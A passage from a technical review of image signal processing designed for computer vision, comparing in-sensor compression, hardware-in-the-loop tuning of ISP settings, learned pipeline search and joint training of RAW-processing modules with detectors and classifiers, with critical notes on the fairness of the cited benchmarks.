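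Other designs process data inside the sensor so that less has to leave it. Datta and colleagues propose connecting the two green pixels of each Bayer block during readout, which averages them without any digital processing, and then reducing 12-bit readings to 8 bits. This cuts the data by 50%, from 48 bits per block to 24. They report a 75% saving because they add two percentages that should not be added together. The sensor itself uses about 5% more energy.

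The energy saved by sending less data depends on the connection. *CoViS* (2026) describes a system that reduces each image to a few compact tokens near the sensor and sends only these to the main processor. Its energy budget covers readout, computation near the sensor, communication and the neural network, but has no entry for an ISP. Reading out a 224×224 colour image takes 9.57 µJ. At the energy per bit that *CoViS* gives, sending the whole image would take about 8 µJ over a wire and about 6,000 µJ over an efficient radio link. A battery-powered camera that streams pictures by radio therefore saves far more energy by sending less data than by any change to its ISP. With a wired connection, the neural network uses the most energy, still 85.3 µJ per frame after *CoViS* has cut the whole system's energy to about 1/39 of that of a small vision transformer working on full images.

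Stacking a processing chip directly under the sensor further reduces the energy needed to move an image off the sensor. *OASIS* (2025) puts the energy for moving a 224×224 image through the vertical connections at 0.94 µJ. A small network on the stacked chip compresses the image before it goes to the main processor. *Hardware-Aware Learned Representation Compression for Distributed In-Sensor Vision* (2026) uses the same figure and finds that sending data to the outside processor dominates total energy use.

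Networks that run this close to the sensor need training images that look like that sensor's RAW data. *ReRAW* (2025) converts large collections of finished pictures into RAW images for one camera, so the conversion has to be redone for each new sensor.

A system can also skip most pictures entirely. *An Ultra-Low-Power Image Signal Processor for Hierarchical Image Recognition* (An, Schiferl and colleagues, 2020) describes a University of Michigan chip that keeps its ISP but uses it sparingly. The chip first looks for a person in an image of just 32×20 pixels. It requests a full frame only if it finds one, and then demosaics only the blocks that differ from a stored background, typically 12% of the total. The whole chip runs on 170 µW at five frames per second. Even here, the networks that detect and recognise faces use far more energy (255 and 222 µJ) than finding the changed blocks (2.3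 µJ per frame).

*EPIC* (2026) applies the idea to augmented-reality glasses, with a circuit inside the sensor that skips frames. The system uses 24.3 times less energy than one that captures, compresses and stores the full video. A fairer comparison is with a simpler system that records fewer frames and has similar accuracy, and *EPIC* uses 2.4 times less energy than that.

*OpenGlass* (2026) replaces the ordinary camera in a pair of glasses with an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, so there is no Bayer frame to process. Each recognition takes 5.2 mJ, but starting the system takes 97 mJ, about as much as 19 recognitions. The 75% estimate by Buckler and colleagues leaves out start-up energy, which a phone might use each time it switched between photography and vision modes. *OpenGlass* avoids most start-ups by leaving a low-power chip on permanently and waking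 the rest of the system only when the wearer's hands have been moving for a while.

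## Tuning the settings of an existing processor for recognition accuracy

Besides leaving stages out, a developer can change how the remaining ones work. An ISP chip has tens to hundreds of settings, such as the strength of the denoiser, the amount of sharpening and the shape of the tone curve. Engineers normally choose these settings to make pictures look good. A company that builds cars or security cameras can instead choose them for recognition accuracy without a new chip.

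### The missing gradient

Let x be a RAW image, y the correct answer for it (for example, a box around every pedestrian), f a trained vision model and θ the list of settings. The task loss L is a number that grows with the model's errors. The aim is to find

θ* = argmin over θ of the average of L(f(ISP(x; θ)), y)

which means the settings that give the lowest average loss over a set of labelled images. The model f stays as it is.

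Network training solves problems of this form by following gradients. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂picture × ∂picture/∂θ

Software can compute the first factor because the vision model is a network. Computing the second would require knowing how the chip works internally, and makers reveal little more than which settings exist and their ranges. Some settings also have no derivative because they take only discrete values. A switch between two algorithms is either 0 or 1, and a noise threshold may be a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Trying every combination is impractical too, since 28 on/off switches alone allow about 268 million.

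Black-box optimisation means searching over the settings without knowing how the ISP works. It needs control of the settings, which the developer of a phone app doesn't have.

### Imitating the chip with a network

One way round the problem is to build a stand-in that does have gradients. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Black-Box Image Processing Using Differentiable Proxies* (2019), Tseng and colleagues train a network g to imitate the whole ISP. They apply it both to pictures for people and to vision tasks. The procedure is roughly this:

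1. Run the ISP on RAW images with many different settings and keep the outputs.
2. Train the weights w of the network until g(x, θ; w) closely matches ISP(x; θ).
3. Freeze w, put g in front of the vision model and adjust θ by gradient descent on L(f(g(x, θ; w)), y).
4. Load the resulting θ into the real ISP.

Gradient descent finds settings that work well for the imitating network g, but they work well for the chip only if g imitates it accurately at those settings. Yu, Li and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *ReconfigISP* with a related method that gives each processing stage its own imitating network. They keep retraining these networks on the images that come up during the search. When they left out the retraining, the search settled on a worse pipeline, whose pictures scored 21.0 dB instead of 23.3 dB for similarity to reference photographs (higher is better).

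### Searching on the chip itself

Mosleh, Sharma and colleagues, in *Hardware-in-the-loop End-to-end Optimization of Camera Image Processing Pipelines* (2020), do without the imitation. Two of them, Fahim Mannan and Felix Heide, had also worked on the proxy method. Their search sends stored RAW images through the real chip and uses only the scores that come out at the end. It is a variant of CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that improves its guesses in batches:

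1. Sample settings across their full ranges, and then concentrate on the parts of each range that gave good scores.
2. Draw a batch of candidates from a Gaussian distribution around the current best guess.
3. For each candidate, process about 100 labelled RAW images on the chip, run the vision model on the output and compute the scores.
4. Move the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates, and stretch it along combinations of settings that work well together.
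5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end pick a winner from all the candidates tried.

About 100 images are enough because an ISP has so few settings compared with the weights of a network. If there are several scores, the algorithm ranks each candidate on every one of them and uses

M = max over l of (wₗ × rankₗ)

where wₗ is the weight of score l. With equal weights, a candidate that ranks second on one score and ninth on another gets a 9, and loses to a candidate that ranks fifth and sixth.

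The main test used a Sony sensor and Arm's Mali-C71, an ISP for cars with 28 settings. The task was to detect objects in street scenes by day and night with a Faster R-CNN that stayed fixed. The table gives mean average precision and mean average recall (the share of objects found), both out of 100. For precision, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

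| Settings of the Mali-C71 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 13 | 12 |
| Expert, tuned for looks | 14 | 13 |
| Proxy network (Tseng and colleagues) | 26 | 23 |
| Expert, tuned for detection | 32 | 28 |
| Search on the chip | 44 | 38 |

The expert took a month to reach 32, and used an observation Mosleh and colleagues had already made, that the automatic search raised local contrast around objects.

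Some of the search's 18-point lead over the proxy method may come from a difference in what the two methods optimised. The proxy method requires a loss with a gradient, so it had to use one based on the position and class of each box, while the search could optimise precision and recall directly. The comparison on picture quality was fairer because both methods used the same loss. The search still did better, with 21.5 dB against 19.5 dB on the Arm chip and 18.4 dB against 17.7 dB on an OnSemi chip, where the proxy method also did slightly worse than the expert (18.0 dB).

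The gains over an expert's tuning for looks were smaller on a simulated ISP with 14 settings. Precision rose from 61 to 75 for cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a set of driving scenes, and from 35 to 39 for the 80 object classes of COCO. The 30-point gain on the Arm chip is probably due as much to the poor starting point as to the search, because the expert's settings for looks barely beat the defaults.

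The settings also have to be tuned together. When Mosleh and colleagues used an earlier method to tune the simulated ISP one block at a time, precision on COCO was 20, compared with 39 for the joint search.

### Adding small trainable blocks

Intel's *VisionISP* tunes the denoiser of an existing ISP and adds two small trainable blocks after it. The goal is to raise the vision model's accuracy and reduce the amount of data sent to it.

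One method keeps the denoiser's algorithm and changes only its settings. It tunes them by comparing a denoised image with a clean one, using the values inside a trained network instead of the pixels. On KITTI images with artificial noise, this raised average precision from 34.9 to 42.1 at the lowest noise level and from 13.7 to 21.6 at the highest. The baseline had no denoising, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that tuning for a network beats tuning for people. The noise was also extreme, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 even at the lowest level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This may be why denoising helped here but hardly mattered in the experiments by Buckler and colleagues and by Hansen and colleagues.

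The next block adjusts brightness and then throws away bits:

Y′ = Y^γ
output = B + α(Y′ − B)

Y is the brightness channel and B is a blurred copy of Y′. The second line is unsharp masking with α = 1 + κ. Training adjusts only two numbers, γ and α, along with the detector's weights.

| Bits per value | Precision without the block | Precision with the block |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 77.2 | 79.8 |
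| 2 | 69.4 | 79.1 |

With the block, a detector trained on 2-bit pictures did better than one trained on ordinary 8-bit pictures. *VisionISP* infers from this that power consumption could fall by a factor of four, but this estimate is based on bit counts, not measurements of a device.

The last block shrinks the picture. Ordinary shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and can lose a distant pedestrian. The trainable version mixes the colour channels, applies 30 filters of 7×7 pixels at every second position and merges the results into three channels. For pictures of half the width and height, precision was 73.5 with ordinary shrinking and 75.9 with the trainable block. With both blocks and the output cut to 4 bits, precision was 76.2, and the picture held an eighth as much data as a full-size 8-bit one. These figures, too, come from training the detector along with the blocks, so a developer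 who can't retrain the model shouldn't expect the same gains.

### Choosing the stages as well

Other researchers let an algorithm choose which stages to use as well as their settings. Three such methods differ in how much they adapt to each image.

| Method | Stages and their order | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| *ReconfigISP* (2021) | same for all images in a task and dataset | same for all images |
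| *AdaptiveISP* (2024) | chosen for each image | chosen for each image |
| *POS-ISP* (2026) | same for all images in a task | chosen for each image |

*ReconfigISP* picks from a pool of 22 algorithms to fill five steps. During the search, every step runs all of its candidate algorithms and blends their outputs:

output = a₁·f₁(input) + a₂·f₂(input) + … 

The weights a are positive, add up to 1, and have gradients, so training can adjust them. The search drops any algorithm whose weight falls below a fifth of the largest weight in its step. At the end, each step keeps only the algorithm with the largest weight, and the original algorithms replace their imitations. There are only 226 numbers to learn.

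Yu and colleagues could therefore manage with 50 labelled photographs of dark streets, taken with a OnePlus 6T phone. On another 91, a fixed YOLOv3 detector reached a precision of 60.1 with the chosen pipeline, compared with 31.8 for Lightroom's default rendering and 51.5 for a conventional software ISP. The best of more than 1,000 randomly assembled pipelines reached 56.6 after tuning, so tuning for the detector by itself provides much of the benefit.

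*AdaptiveISP* builds the pipeline one stage at a time by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the network looks at the picture so far and selects one of ten stages and its settings. The reward is

r = D(before) − D(after) − P

where D is the error of a fixed YOLOv3 detector and P is a penalty, for example for using the same stage twice. Adding the running time of each stage to P gives faster pipelines. On dark photographs, this cut the average time from 14.7 to 9.2 ms and precision from 47.1 to 45.9. (These scores and the ones below are averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, which makes them lower than scores that require only 50%.) Without the time penalty, the network removed colour from every test image, since colour noise is strong in dark pictures.

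It is less clear that each image needs its own pipeline. *AdaptiveISP* includes a test on three groups of images that had received different pipelines. Swapping pipelines between groups lowered precision at 50% overlap by at most 0.9 points, and in one case raised it by 0.1 points.

*POS-ISP* keeps the order of the stages fixed after training, which suits hardware because the order is often built into the chip. During training, one network generates complete sequences of stages and another predicts the settings from a 64×64 thumbnail. The reward depends only on the detector's loss for the final image, so training doesn't require estimating the value of a partial pipeline. Over three training runs, precision was 47.8 with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 47.1 and 0.25 for *AdaptiveISP*. The default version uses all ten stages, but adding a time penalty reduced this to three and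 lowered precision by only 0.1 points. The three-stage pipeline takes 32 ms for a 512×512 image on the processor of a Samsung Galaxy S10.

### A camera that did worse than its own RAW data

*POS-ISP* also includes a comparison, for dark scenes only, with the JPEGs from the cameras that took the test photographs. The models were trained on ordinary COCO images and stayed fixed. The RAW input had already been through demosaicing and basic corrections such as black level.

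| Input | Detecting objects | Outlining objects |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's JPEG | 37.6 | 20.1 |
| RAW | 44.1 | 27.8 |
| *ReconfigISP* | 43.7 | 24.2 |
| *AdaptiveISP* | 47.2 | 25.2 |
| *POS-ISP* | 47.8 | 32.1 |

The camera's own processing lowered detection by 6.5 points compared with RAW input. Datta and colleagues found the opposite when they gave RAW images to a detector trained on processed images. Darkness is a likely reason for the difference, because denoising and JPEG compression can remove faint detail from a dark scene, although nobody tested the camera's stages separately here. In daylight, the camera's processing seems to do little harm. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) reports a score of 88.3 for the default ISP and 87.7 for demosaicing alone on the daytime photographs of PASCAL RAW, with detectors trained for the task.

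On the same dark photographs, *AdaptiveISP* reports 46.1 for a conventional pipeline with fixed settings tuned by the proxy method. Roughly, switching from the camera's JPEG to RAW input adds 6.5 points, good fixed settings add about 2, and adapting the settings to each image adds another 1 to 2. A developer with limited time would get most of the benefit from the first two steps.

*ReconfigISP* and *AdaptiveISP* gave worse results than RAW input for outlining objects, even after training on that task. A processor that improves the average score can also lower the score on individual images. On a mix of dark and well-lit scenes, *POS-ISP* lowered the detection score for 12% of images compared with RAW input, and *ReconfigISP* did so for 25%.

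### Do the settings carry over?

Settings for one ISP can't be used on a different one. For example, the 28 values for the Mali-C71 can't be loaded into the OnSemi chip, which has 12 settings. It is more useful to test whether tuned processing still works when the detector, the sensor or the scenes change.

Settings tuned for one detector may not suit another. Earlier tuning studies, as Chen and colleagues summarise them, found that detection models respond differently to changes in brightness, contrast and colour. The best direct test is in *AdaptiveISP*, which applied processing learned with YOLOv3 to two detectors not used in the training. Precision was higher than with the camera's JPEGs for both, rising from 39.2 to 47.2 for YOLOX and from 35.9 to 52.0 for DDQ, which has a very different design. These gains are large, but the comparison doesn't include plain RAW input. YOLOv3 gained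 6.5 points from RAW input alone, so the other two might have gained a good part of their improvement without any tuning.

Two other results are weaker evidence of transfer. *POS-ISP* raised the precision of the newer YOLOv13 from 34.8 on RAW input to 38.1, but only after a new round of training with that detector. *VisionISP* reused its frozen shrinking block with a larger network and still beat ordinary shrinking. However, that network had been trained on the block's output, so the test doesn't show whether the block helps a model that is already trained.

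There is little evidence on how well tuning transfers between cameras. *AdaptiveISP* was trained on photographs from a Canon camera and scored 45.0 on the OnePlus phone's images, slightly ahead of fixed settings tuned on the same photographs (43.8). After training on 50 of the phone's images, it scored 47.3 on the remaining 91. The two test sets overlap but aren't identical, so the loss in score from changing cameras could be somewhat more or less than 2 points.

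A change of lighting can reduce accuracy more than a change of camera. *POS-ISP* retrained *ReconfigISP* with YOLOv13 on a mix of dark and well-lit scenes, and precision fell to 14.0, compared with 44.3 for RAW input. The search had selected strong brightening, which suited the dark scenes but washed out the well-lit ones because the settings were fixed. Testing only on night scenes would not have revealed this problem.

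Retuning takes less work than collecting a new training set, but it must be repeated for every new model. *AdaptiveISP* and *POS-ISP* each need about 24 hours of training on one graphics processor, and *POS-ISP* needs a separate run for each task. A camera that feeds several models must either process each frame several times or use settings that are a compromise between them.

It is unclear how bad the compromise would be. Yu and colleagues retuned the settings of a pipeline that their search had chosen for good-looking photographs. Its detection precision was 35.2, compared with 60.1 for the pipeline chosen for detection. In a similar test, *POS-ISP* lost less than 1 point when it used an order of stages chosen for another task. It can still adjust the settings to each image, which may make up for an unsuitable order.

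### Pictures that people also have to look at

Settings that help a detector often make images look worse to people. The best detection settings that Mosleh and colleagues found left more noise in the image than the settings an expert chose for appearance. *AdaptiveISP* turns dark scenes nearly grey, and the detection pipeline in *ReconfigISP* omits white balance, so its images have a colour cast. Even after it was retuned for appearance, the *ReconfigISP* detection pipeline reached 20.6 dB on photographs from a Samsung S7, compared with 23.3 dB for a pipeline chosen for photography.

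This matters little for a camera whose pictures nobody sees. In a car, though, the same camera may supply both the driver's display and the detector. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UniISP*, train one learned ISP for both purposes at the carmaker Li Auto, using a combined loss:

loss = λ·H + (1 − λ)·M, where λ = M/(H + M)

H measures how far the picture is from a good photograph, and M is the detector's loss. The weight λ is computed from running averages of the two and changes during training. It makes both weighted terms about H·M/(H + M), so neither dominates. Keeping the terms equal is convenient for training, but a carmaker might reasonably want to give the detector more weight than the display.

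## Training the image processing together with the network

Tuning a chip changes its settings but not its algorithms. A developer with access to RAW data can instead replace the processing after capture with trainable software and train it together with the vision model. Every step of the processing then has a gradient, so the developer no longer needs to search over fixed hardware settings.

### One loss for both parts

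Joint training extends the formula for tuning a chip. A trainable module g with weights θ takes the place of the ISP and turns the RAW image x into a picture p, and the weights w of the vision model f are no longer fixed. The aim is to find

θ*, w* = argmin over θ and w of the average of L(f(g(x; θ); w), y)

where y is again the correct answer and L the task loss. Each training step works as follows:

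1. The module turns a batch of labelled RAW images into pictures.
2. The vision model makes its predictions, and L measures the errors.
3. Backpropagation computes the gradient of L for w, then continues through p into the module to compute the one for θ.
4. The optimiser changes w and θ slightly in the direction that lowers L.

The loss L does not depend on how the processed image p looks to a person, so the module may leave noise in the sky or exaggerate the outline of a dog if that lowers the classification error.

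### The denoiser in Dirty Pixels

The best-known early system of this kind is *Dirty Pixels* (2017), which Steven Diamond and colleagues at Stanford University developed for classifying photographs taken in very dim light. It starts from a model of how the sensor produces its readings:

y = clip(α·Poisson(Ax/α) + N(0, σ²))

In this formula, y is the sensor's reading, not a label, and x is the clean image the system tries to recover. A is what happens to the light before the sensor measures it, such as lens blur. The Poisson term is shot noise, the normal term is read noise, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Before clipping, the variance is α·Ax + σ², the same form as the s·x + r that Brooks and colleagues use. In dim light, the camera raises the ISO to keep the picture equally bright, which also raises α.

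Recovering x means finding an image that explains the readings and is also plausible. The system alternates between two steps:

1. A small network takes the current estimate and proposes a better image v.
2. A correction pulls v back towards the measurements. If there is no blur, each colour value that the sensor measured becomes (y + γv)/(1 + γ), and each value that it did not measure stays at v.

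The larger γ is, the more the estimate relies on the network rather than the sensor. Conventional solvers repeat such steps until the estimate stops changing. Diamond and colleagues instead fix the number of repetitions, a technique called unrolling, which turns the loop into an ordinary network of known depth. The classification loss can then train the small networks inside it, so a "plausible" image comes to mean one that the classifier can use.

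The 2017 experiment simulated ImageNet photographs taken at 3 lux, roughly the light of late dusk. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct.

| System | Top-1 accuracy at 3 lux |
|---|---|
| Pretrained Inception-v4 | 45.5% |
| The same network after BM3D, a conventional denoiser | 47.4% |
| Inception-v4 fine-tuned on noisy images | 64.5% |
| Denoiser and Inception-v4 fine-tuned together | 69.6% |

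Fine-tuning the classifier alone on noisy images accounts for 19.0 of the 24.1 points between the pretrained network and the joint system, and it doesn't require a new ISP. The trainable denoiser adds the other 5.1 points, which is still a useful gain.

The denoiser also needs to know the noise level and the lens blur in advance. For a real camera, someone has to photograph test charts at several ISO settings, fit the noise parameters α and σ to the results, and measure the blur across the field of view. The system can then look up the noise level from the ISO of each shot.

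### What changed in 2021

In the journal version, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues extended the module to demosaicing, so A now includes the colour-filter mosaic as well. They also put the Anscombe transform in front of it:

T(c) = 2√(c + 3/8)

The noise in a pixel that receives m photons on average has a standard deviation of √m. The slope of T at m is about 1/√m, so after the transform the standard deviation is about 1 at any brightness. For example, noise of ±10 in a pixel with 100 photons and ±100 in one with 10,000 photons both become about ±1. The network therefore doesn't have to learn a different noise strength for every brightness.

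The classifier also changed, from Inception-v4 to the much smaller MobileNet-v1, and the new tests covered ranges of light levels as well as single levels. The most useful addition was a wider set of baselines, including classifiers fine-tuned on the output of a conventional ISP. The table shows top-1 accuracy on simulated images. The Myriad 2 is a commercial vision chip with its own ISP, and the U-Net is a network trained to turn dark RAW images into clean photographs.

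| Processing and classifier | 3 lux | 2 to 200 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 ISP, pretrained classifier | 0.2% | 17.8% |
| Myriad 2 ISP, fine-tuned classifier | 23.5% | 21.8% |
| U-Net, fine-tuned classifier | 29.9% | 20.2% |
| Simple demosaicing, classifier trained from scratch | 23.5% | 42.7% |
| Joint system | 30.5% | 48.5% |

The joint system was best in both columns, but its lead depends heavily on the baseline. At 3 lux, it was only 0.6 points ahead of the U-Net, which was trained to produce clean pictures. Over the wide range, it was 5.8 points ahead of the classifier trained on demosaiced RAW data and more than 26 points ahead of the one fine-tuned on the Myriad's pictures.

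That last gap looks too large, because the classifier fine-tuned on the Myriad's output did slightly worse over 2 to 200 lux than at 3 lux, although most of the wide range is brighter and therefore easier. Diamond and colleagues take this as a sign that conventional ISPs handle changing light poorly. It's also possible that fine-tuning didn't work well here, since the RAW classifier gained 19 points between the same two conditions. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained from scratch on the Myriad's images, which would have helped to settle this.

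The new version also tests the system on 1,103 real photographs of 40 ImageNet classes, taken with a Google Pixel phone. The joint system classified 33.1% correctly, compared with 27.0% for the classifier trained on demosaiced RAW data. Leaving out the Anscombe transform lowered the joint system's accuracy to 28.5%. The Pixel's own ISP scored 1.4%, but with a classifier not retrained for dark pictures. The exposure time was also fixed at 1/10,000 of a second, far shorter than a phone would normally choose in the dark. This comparison therefore provides little evidence of how the joint system would compare with a phone's usual night processing and a properly retrained classifier.

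The processing module adds about 1% to the number of weights but raises the arithmetic for a 128×128 image from 181 to 282 million operations. The phone prototype classified about 60 images per second, compared with 80 for MobileNet alone, but the phone sent its RAW data to a graphics processor in a data centre. Diamond and colleagues also note that the camera still chooses the exposure and white balance, a limitation that joint training doesn't remove by itself.

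### DeepISP was trained for people

Dirty Pixels learns to produce a label from RAW data, whereas DeepISP learns to produce a photograph. The two are often grouped together because both learn "end to end".

*DeepISP* (Schwartz, Giryes and Bronstein, 2018) uses a stack of small filters to remove noise and demosaicing errors. Another network takes the whole picture as input and predicts 30 numbers, which define a quadratic colour transformation applied to every pixel. For the training data, a Samsung S7 on a tripod photographed each of 110 scenes twice, once at its automatic exposure and once at about a quarter of that exposure time. DeepISP received the darker RAW image and learned to reproduce the JPEG that Samsung's own processing made of the brighter one. Its loss combines the difference in colour with a measure of structural similarity.

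The evaluation also measured appearance. Paid raters scored pictures from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and so did a network trained to judge image quality. DeepISP's pictures scored higher than the phone ISP's on both measures. In a separate test of denoising and demosaicing on Panasonic images, DeepISP reached 39.31 dB, against 38.93 dB for the best earlier method. The work is good evidence that a network can replace a phone's ISP for photography. It shouldn't count as evidence for task-driven ISPs, because Schwartz and colleagues didn't test whether any classifier or detector became more accurate.

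### Smaller modules for pretrained detectors

RAW datasets are too small to replace pretraining on ordinary photographs, so newer systems try to connect RAW data to an existing detector with as few added components as possible.

*RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) keeps the familiar stages of an ISP but uses small networks to predict their settings for each image. These settings include a brightness gain, the shape of a blur for denoising, the amount of sharpening and a 3×3 colour matrix. White balance has an adjustable exponent ρ, which gives the grey-world rule at ρ = 1 and balances the brightest values when ρ is very large. A tiny network then serves as the colour lookup table. RAW-Adapter also merges features from the intermediate images into several layers of the detector, so information that a later ISP stage discards can still reach it.

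UniISP, Li Auto's system for balancing the driver's picture against the detector's accuracy, uses a larger image-to-image network instead of separate stages. Its feature adapter splits what the network extracts from the RAW image into coarse and fine detail and feeds both into the detector. The detector therefore receives both a good-looking picture and information the picture may lack.

FreqAdapt uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Li and Li assign white balance, brightness, gamma and denoising to the amplitudes, and colour correction and sharpening to the phases. Trainable weights then blend the result with the original image. The assignment is exact for white balance, because multiplying a colour channel by a constant multiplies its amplitudes and does not change its phases. It is much less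 accurate for the other operations. For example, gamma compression acts on each pixel separately, which is different from raising the amplitudes to a power, and a colour correction matrix generally changes both amplitudes and phases. It is safer to think of FreqAdapt as a small trainable filter than as another form of ISP.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ILLRAW*, skip the intermediate picture and replace the detector's first layer with their own module. One part of the module estimates a map of bright and dark regions. Another extracts two sets of features, one guided by the green pixels and the other by the red and blue ones, because green tends to keep more information in dark regions and saturates sooner in bright ones. The brightness map then controls how the two sets are combined. The first two parts contain no non-linear operations, so after training they collapse into one 5×5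 filter layer and two 3×3 ones.

### How much they gain over ordinary pictures

Most of the tests use a few RAW datasets. PASCAL RAW has daytime street photographs with three object classes. LOD has low-light scenes photographed with both short (LOD-Dark) and long (LOD-Normal) exposures. NOD was shot outdoors at night with a Sony and a Nikon camera. AODRaw, which Li and Li call AROD, has 62 object classes and nine light and weather conditions. The table gives average precision. For FreqAdapt, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50%, and the other scores probably follow the same rule.

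| System, test set and detector | Ordinary pictures | Demosaiced RAW | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-Adapter, LOD, RetinaNet | 58.4 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| RAW-Adapter, LOD, Sparse R-CNN | 53.9 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| UniISP, LOD, RetinaNet | 58.4 | 58.5 | 63.9 |
| UniISP, LOD, Sparse R-CNN | 53.9 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| UniISP, PASCAL RAW, RetinaNet (ResNet-18) | 88.3 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| FreqAdapt, LOD-Dark, Faster R-CNN | 48.3 | 47.2 | 52.6 |
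| FreqAdapt, LOD-Normal, Faster R-CNN | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| FreqAdapt, NOD-Sony, Faster R-CNN | 50.3 | 50.6 | 53.7 |
| FreqAdapt, AODRaw, Cascade R-CNN | 27.9 | 28.6 | 33.8 |

Demosaiced RAW data did about as well as ordinary pictures, except with Sparse R-CNN. Most of the gain therefore came from the trainable module rather than from access to RAW data. FreqAdapt's gain was almost as large on the long exposures of LOD (4.0 points) as on the short ones (4.3), so darkness can't fully explain it.

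Wang, Liang and colleagues tested ILLRAW on AODRaw, LOD and PASCAL RAW. Its gains are clear on AODRaw and strongest in the dark, but they describe its results on the other two sets only as competitive.

The gains are sometimes tiny. On PASCAL RAW with a larger detector, UniISP scored 89.8 and the default ISP 89.6. For outlining objects in photographs from an iPhone XS Max, RAW-Adapter scored 57.64, compared with 57.55 for demosaiced RAW data. Taking the logarithm of the RAW values gave 88.9 on PASCAL RAW with the smaller detector, slightly more than RAW-Adapter's 88.7. This is consistent with Buckler and colleagues' finding that a compressed brightness scale matters more than most other processing.

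### Whether the baselines had the same chance

A joint system has an unfair advantage if its detector trains on the test camera's images while the detector for ordinary pictures is not retrained. The newer comparisons mostly avoid this. Cui and colleagues started the detectors from the same ImageNet weights and trained every method with the same strategy and number of passes through the data. Li and Li partly replicated the RAW-Adapter results. In their run, RAW-Adapter gained 3.4 points over ordinary pictures on LOD-Dark, close to the 3.7 that Cui and colleagues report for RetinaNet.

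UniISP's comparison on LOD is harder to interpret. Its scores for ordinary pictures, demosaiced RAW and the competing methods exactly match those of Cui and colleagues wherever both report them, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. If so, UniISP's reported gain would include the effect of any difference in training. UniISP also learned from outside data that the detector for ordinary pictures did not use. Li and colleagues trained its picture-making network on 46,800 pairs of RAW and finished photographs, then used that network's output as a target in joint training.

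Li and Li gave every method the same training and data augmentation, and started all the detectors from scratch. This treats the inputs equally but removes the main practical advantage of ordinary pictures, the good pretrained weights that exist for them. The comparison therefore can't show whether FreqAdapt on RAW data beats a pretrained detector fine-tuned on ordinary pictures, which a developer would want to know. The ordinary pictures also came from the default settings of RawPy, a free RAW converter, rather than from a camera maker's ISP.

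The main comparisons for RAW-Adapter, UniISP and FreqAdapt don't include a control that trains the same module on ordinary images for the same length of time. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the gain requires RAW data and how much comes from adding a stage that adapts to each image.

The detector's own training remains important, as it was in 2017. With a frozen detector that had learned from ordinary photographs, FreqAdapt's average precision on NOD-Sony was 18.6, compared with 27.6 when the same type of detector trained along with it. (Unlike the scores in the table, these are averages over stricter overlap requirements.)

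### Processing that fits its training light too closely

A module trained on images taken in one kind of light can lower accuracy in another. Cui and colleagues trained detectors on the ordinary daytime images of PASCAL RAW and tested them on 17 altered versions, which simulated conditions such as fog, blur, overexposure and other sensors. RAW-Adapter did better than plain RAW input on seven versions and worse on nine. With overexposure it scored 63.3, compared with 80.5 for plain RAW, and with fog it scored 47.4, compared with 54.7.

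Randomly changing brightness, colour, blur and noise during training fixed most of this. When both methods were trained this way, RAW-Adapter beat plain RAW input on 15 of the 17 versions, though plain RAW input still handled overexposure better (82.1 against 78.9). Switching cameras can also lower scores. On the Nikon images of NOD, UniISP scored 38.4 after training on them but only 32.1 after training on the Sony images, compared with 34.5 for ordinary pictures.

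### What the modules cost

Newer modules do not always need less computation or perform much better than older ones. On LOD, Dirty Pixels scored 61.6 with RetinaNet and 58.8 with Sparse R-CNN, within half a point of RAW-Adapter. The test set has only 430 images, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

RAW-Adapter has 0.2 to 0.8 million weights, compared with 25.6 million in a ResNet-50. However, a module with few weights can still be slow at the front of a network, because it works at full resolution there. In Li and Li's measurements, RAW-Adapter added 12.6 billion operations to a detector that needed 38.2 billion, and raised its precision on NOD-Sony from 25.3 to 25.9. A larger detector with almost the same total number of operations reached 25.7. FreqAdapt added 2.25 billion operations and 19,000 weights, and reached 27.6.

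UniISP is the slowest, taking 0.238 seconds to outline the objects in one image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.121 for RAW-Adapter and 0.085 for simple demosaicing. With the smallest network, the kind a car or phone would be more likely to use, UniISP took 0.192 seconds and RAW-Adapter took 0.038.

### Are good-looking pictures the wrong input?

Most papers on these systems argue that pictures made to please people are not the best input for networks. Diamond and colleagues argue that camera makers use denoising to remove coloured speckle because people dislike it, but the same filter removes fine colour detail that a classifier could use. In one of their examples, a classifier mistakes a Samoyed for a Maltese, a much smaller dog, after conventional processing. The joint system identifies the dog correctly from a picture that is noisier and scores worse on standard measures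 of image quality. They suggest that their module raises contrast around the object and smooths the background, though they infer this from looking at examples.

UniISP is a more direct test because Li and colleagues trained the same image-to-image network in different ways. When the network was trained only to make attractive photographs, a RetinaNet detector using its output scored 55.8 on LOD, less than the 58.5 it scored with demosaiced RAW data. With a photographic network designed for night scenes, the detector scored 49.1. When the UniISP network was trained together with the detector, the score was 62.4, even without the feature adapter. Part of the difference may come from the cameras, since the photographic version of UniISP was trained on images from a Huawei phone and LOD was shot with a Canon.

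However, the jointly trained version of UniISP also had to produce attractive pictures, and it slightly outperformed RAW-Adapter (62.1), which had no such requirement. An attractive picture can therefore also be a good input for a vision model, and the damage seems to come from training for appearance alone.

Wang, Liang and colleagues object to imitating finished photographs at all, arguing that nobody has shown that the images people prefer are optimal for machines, and that forcing RAW data into a photographic form may discard information. But they credit tone mapping with improving detection, and found that weights pretrained on ImageNet still helped their system considerably. So a detector that has learned from millions of finished photographs probably benefits from input with similar brightness and colours, whether or not a person would find the result attractive.

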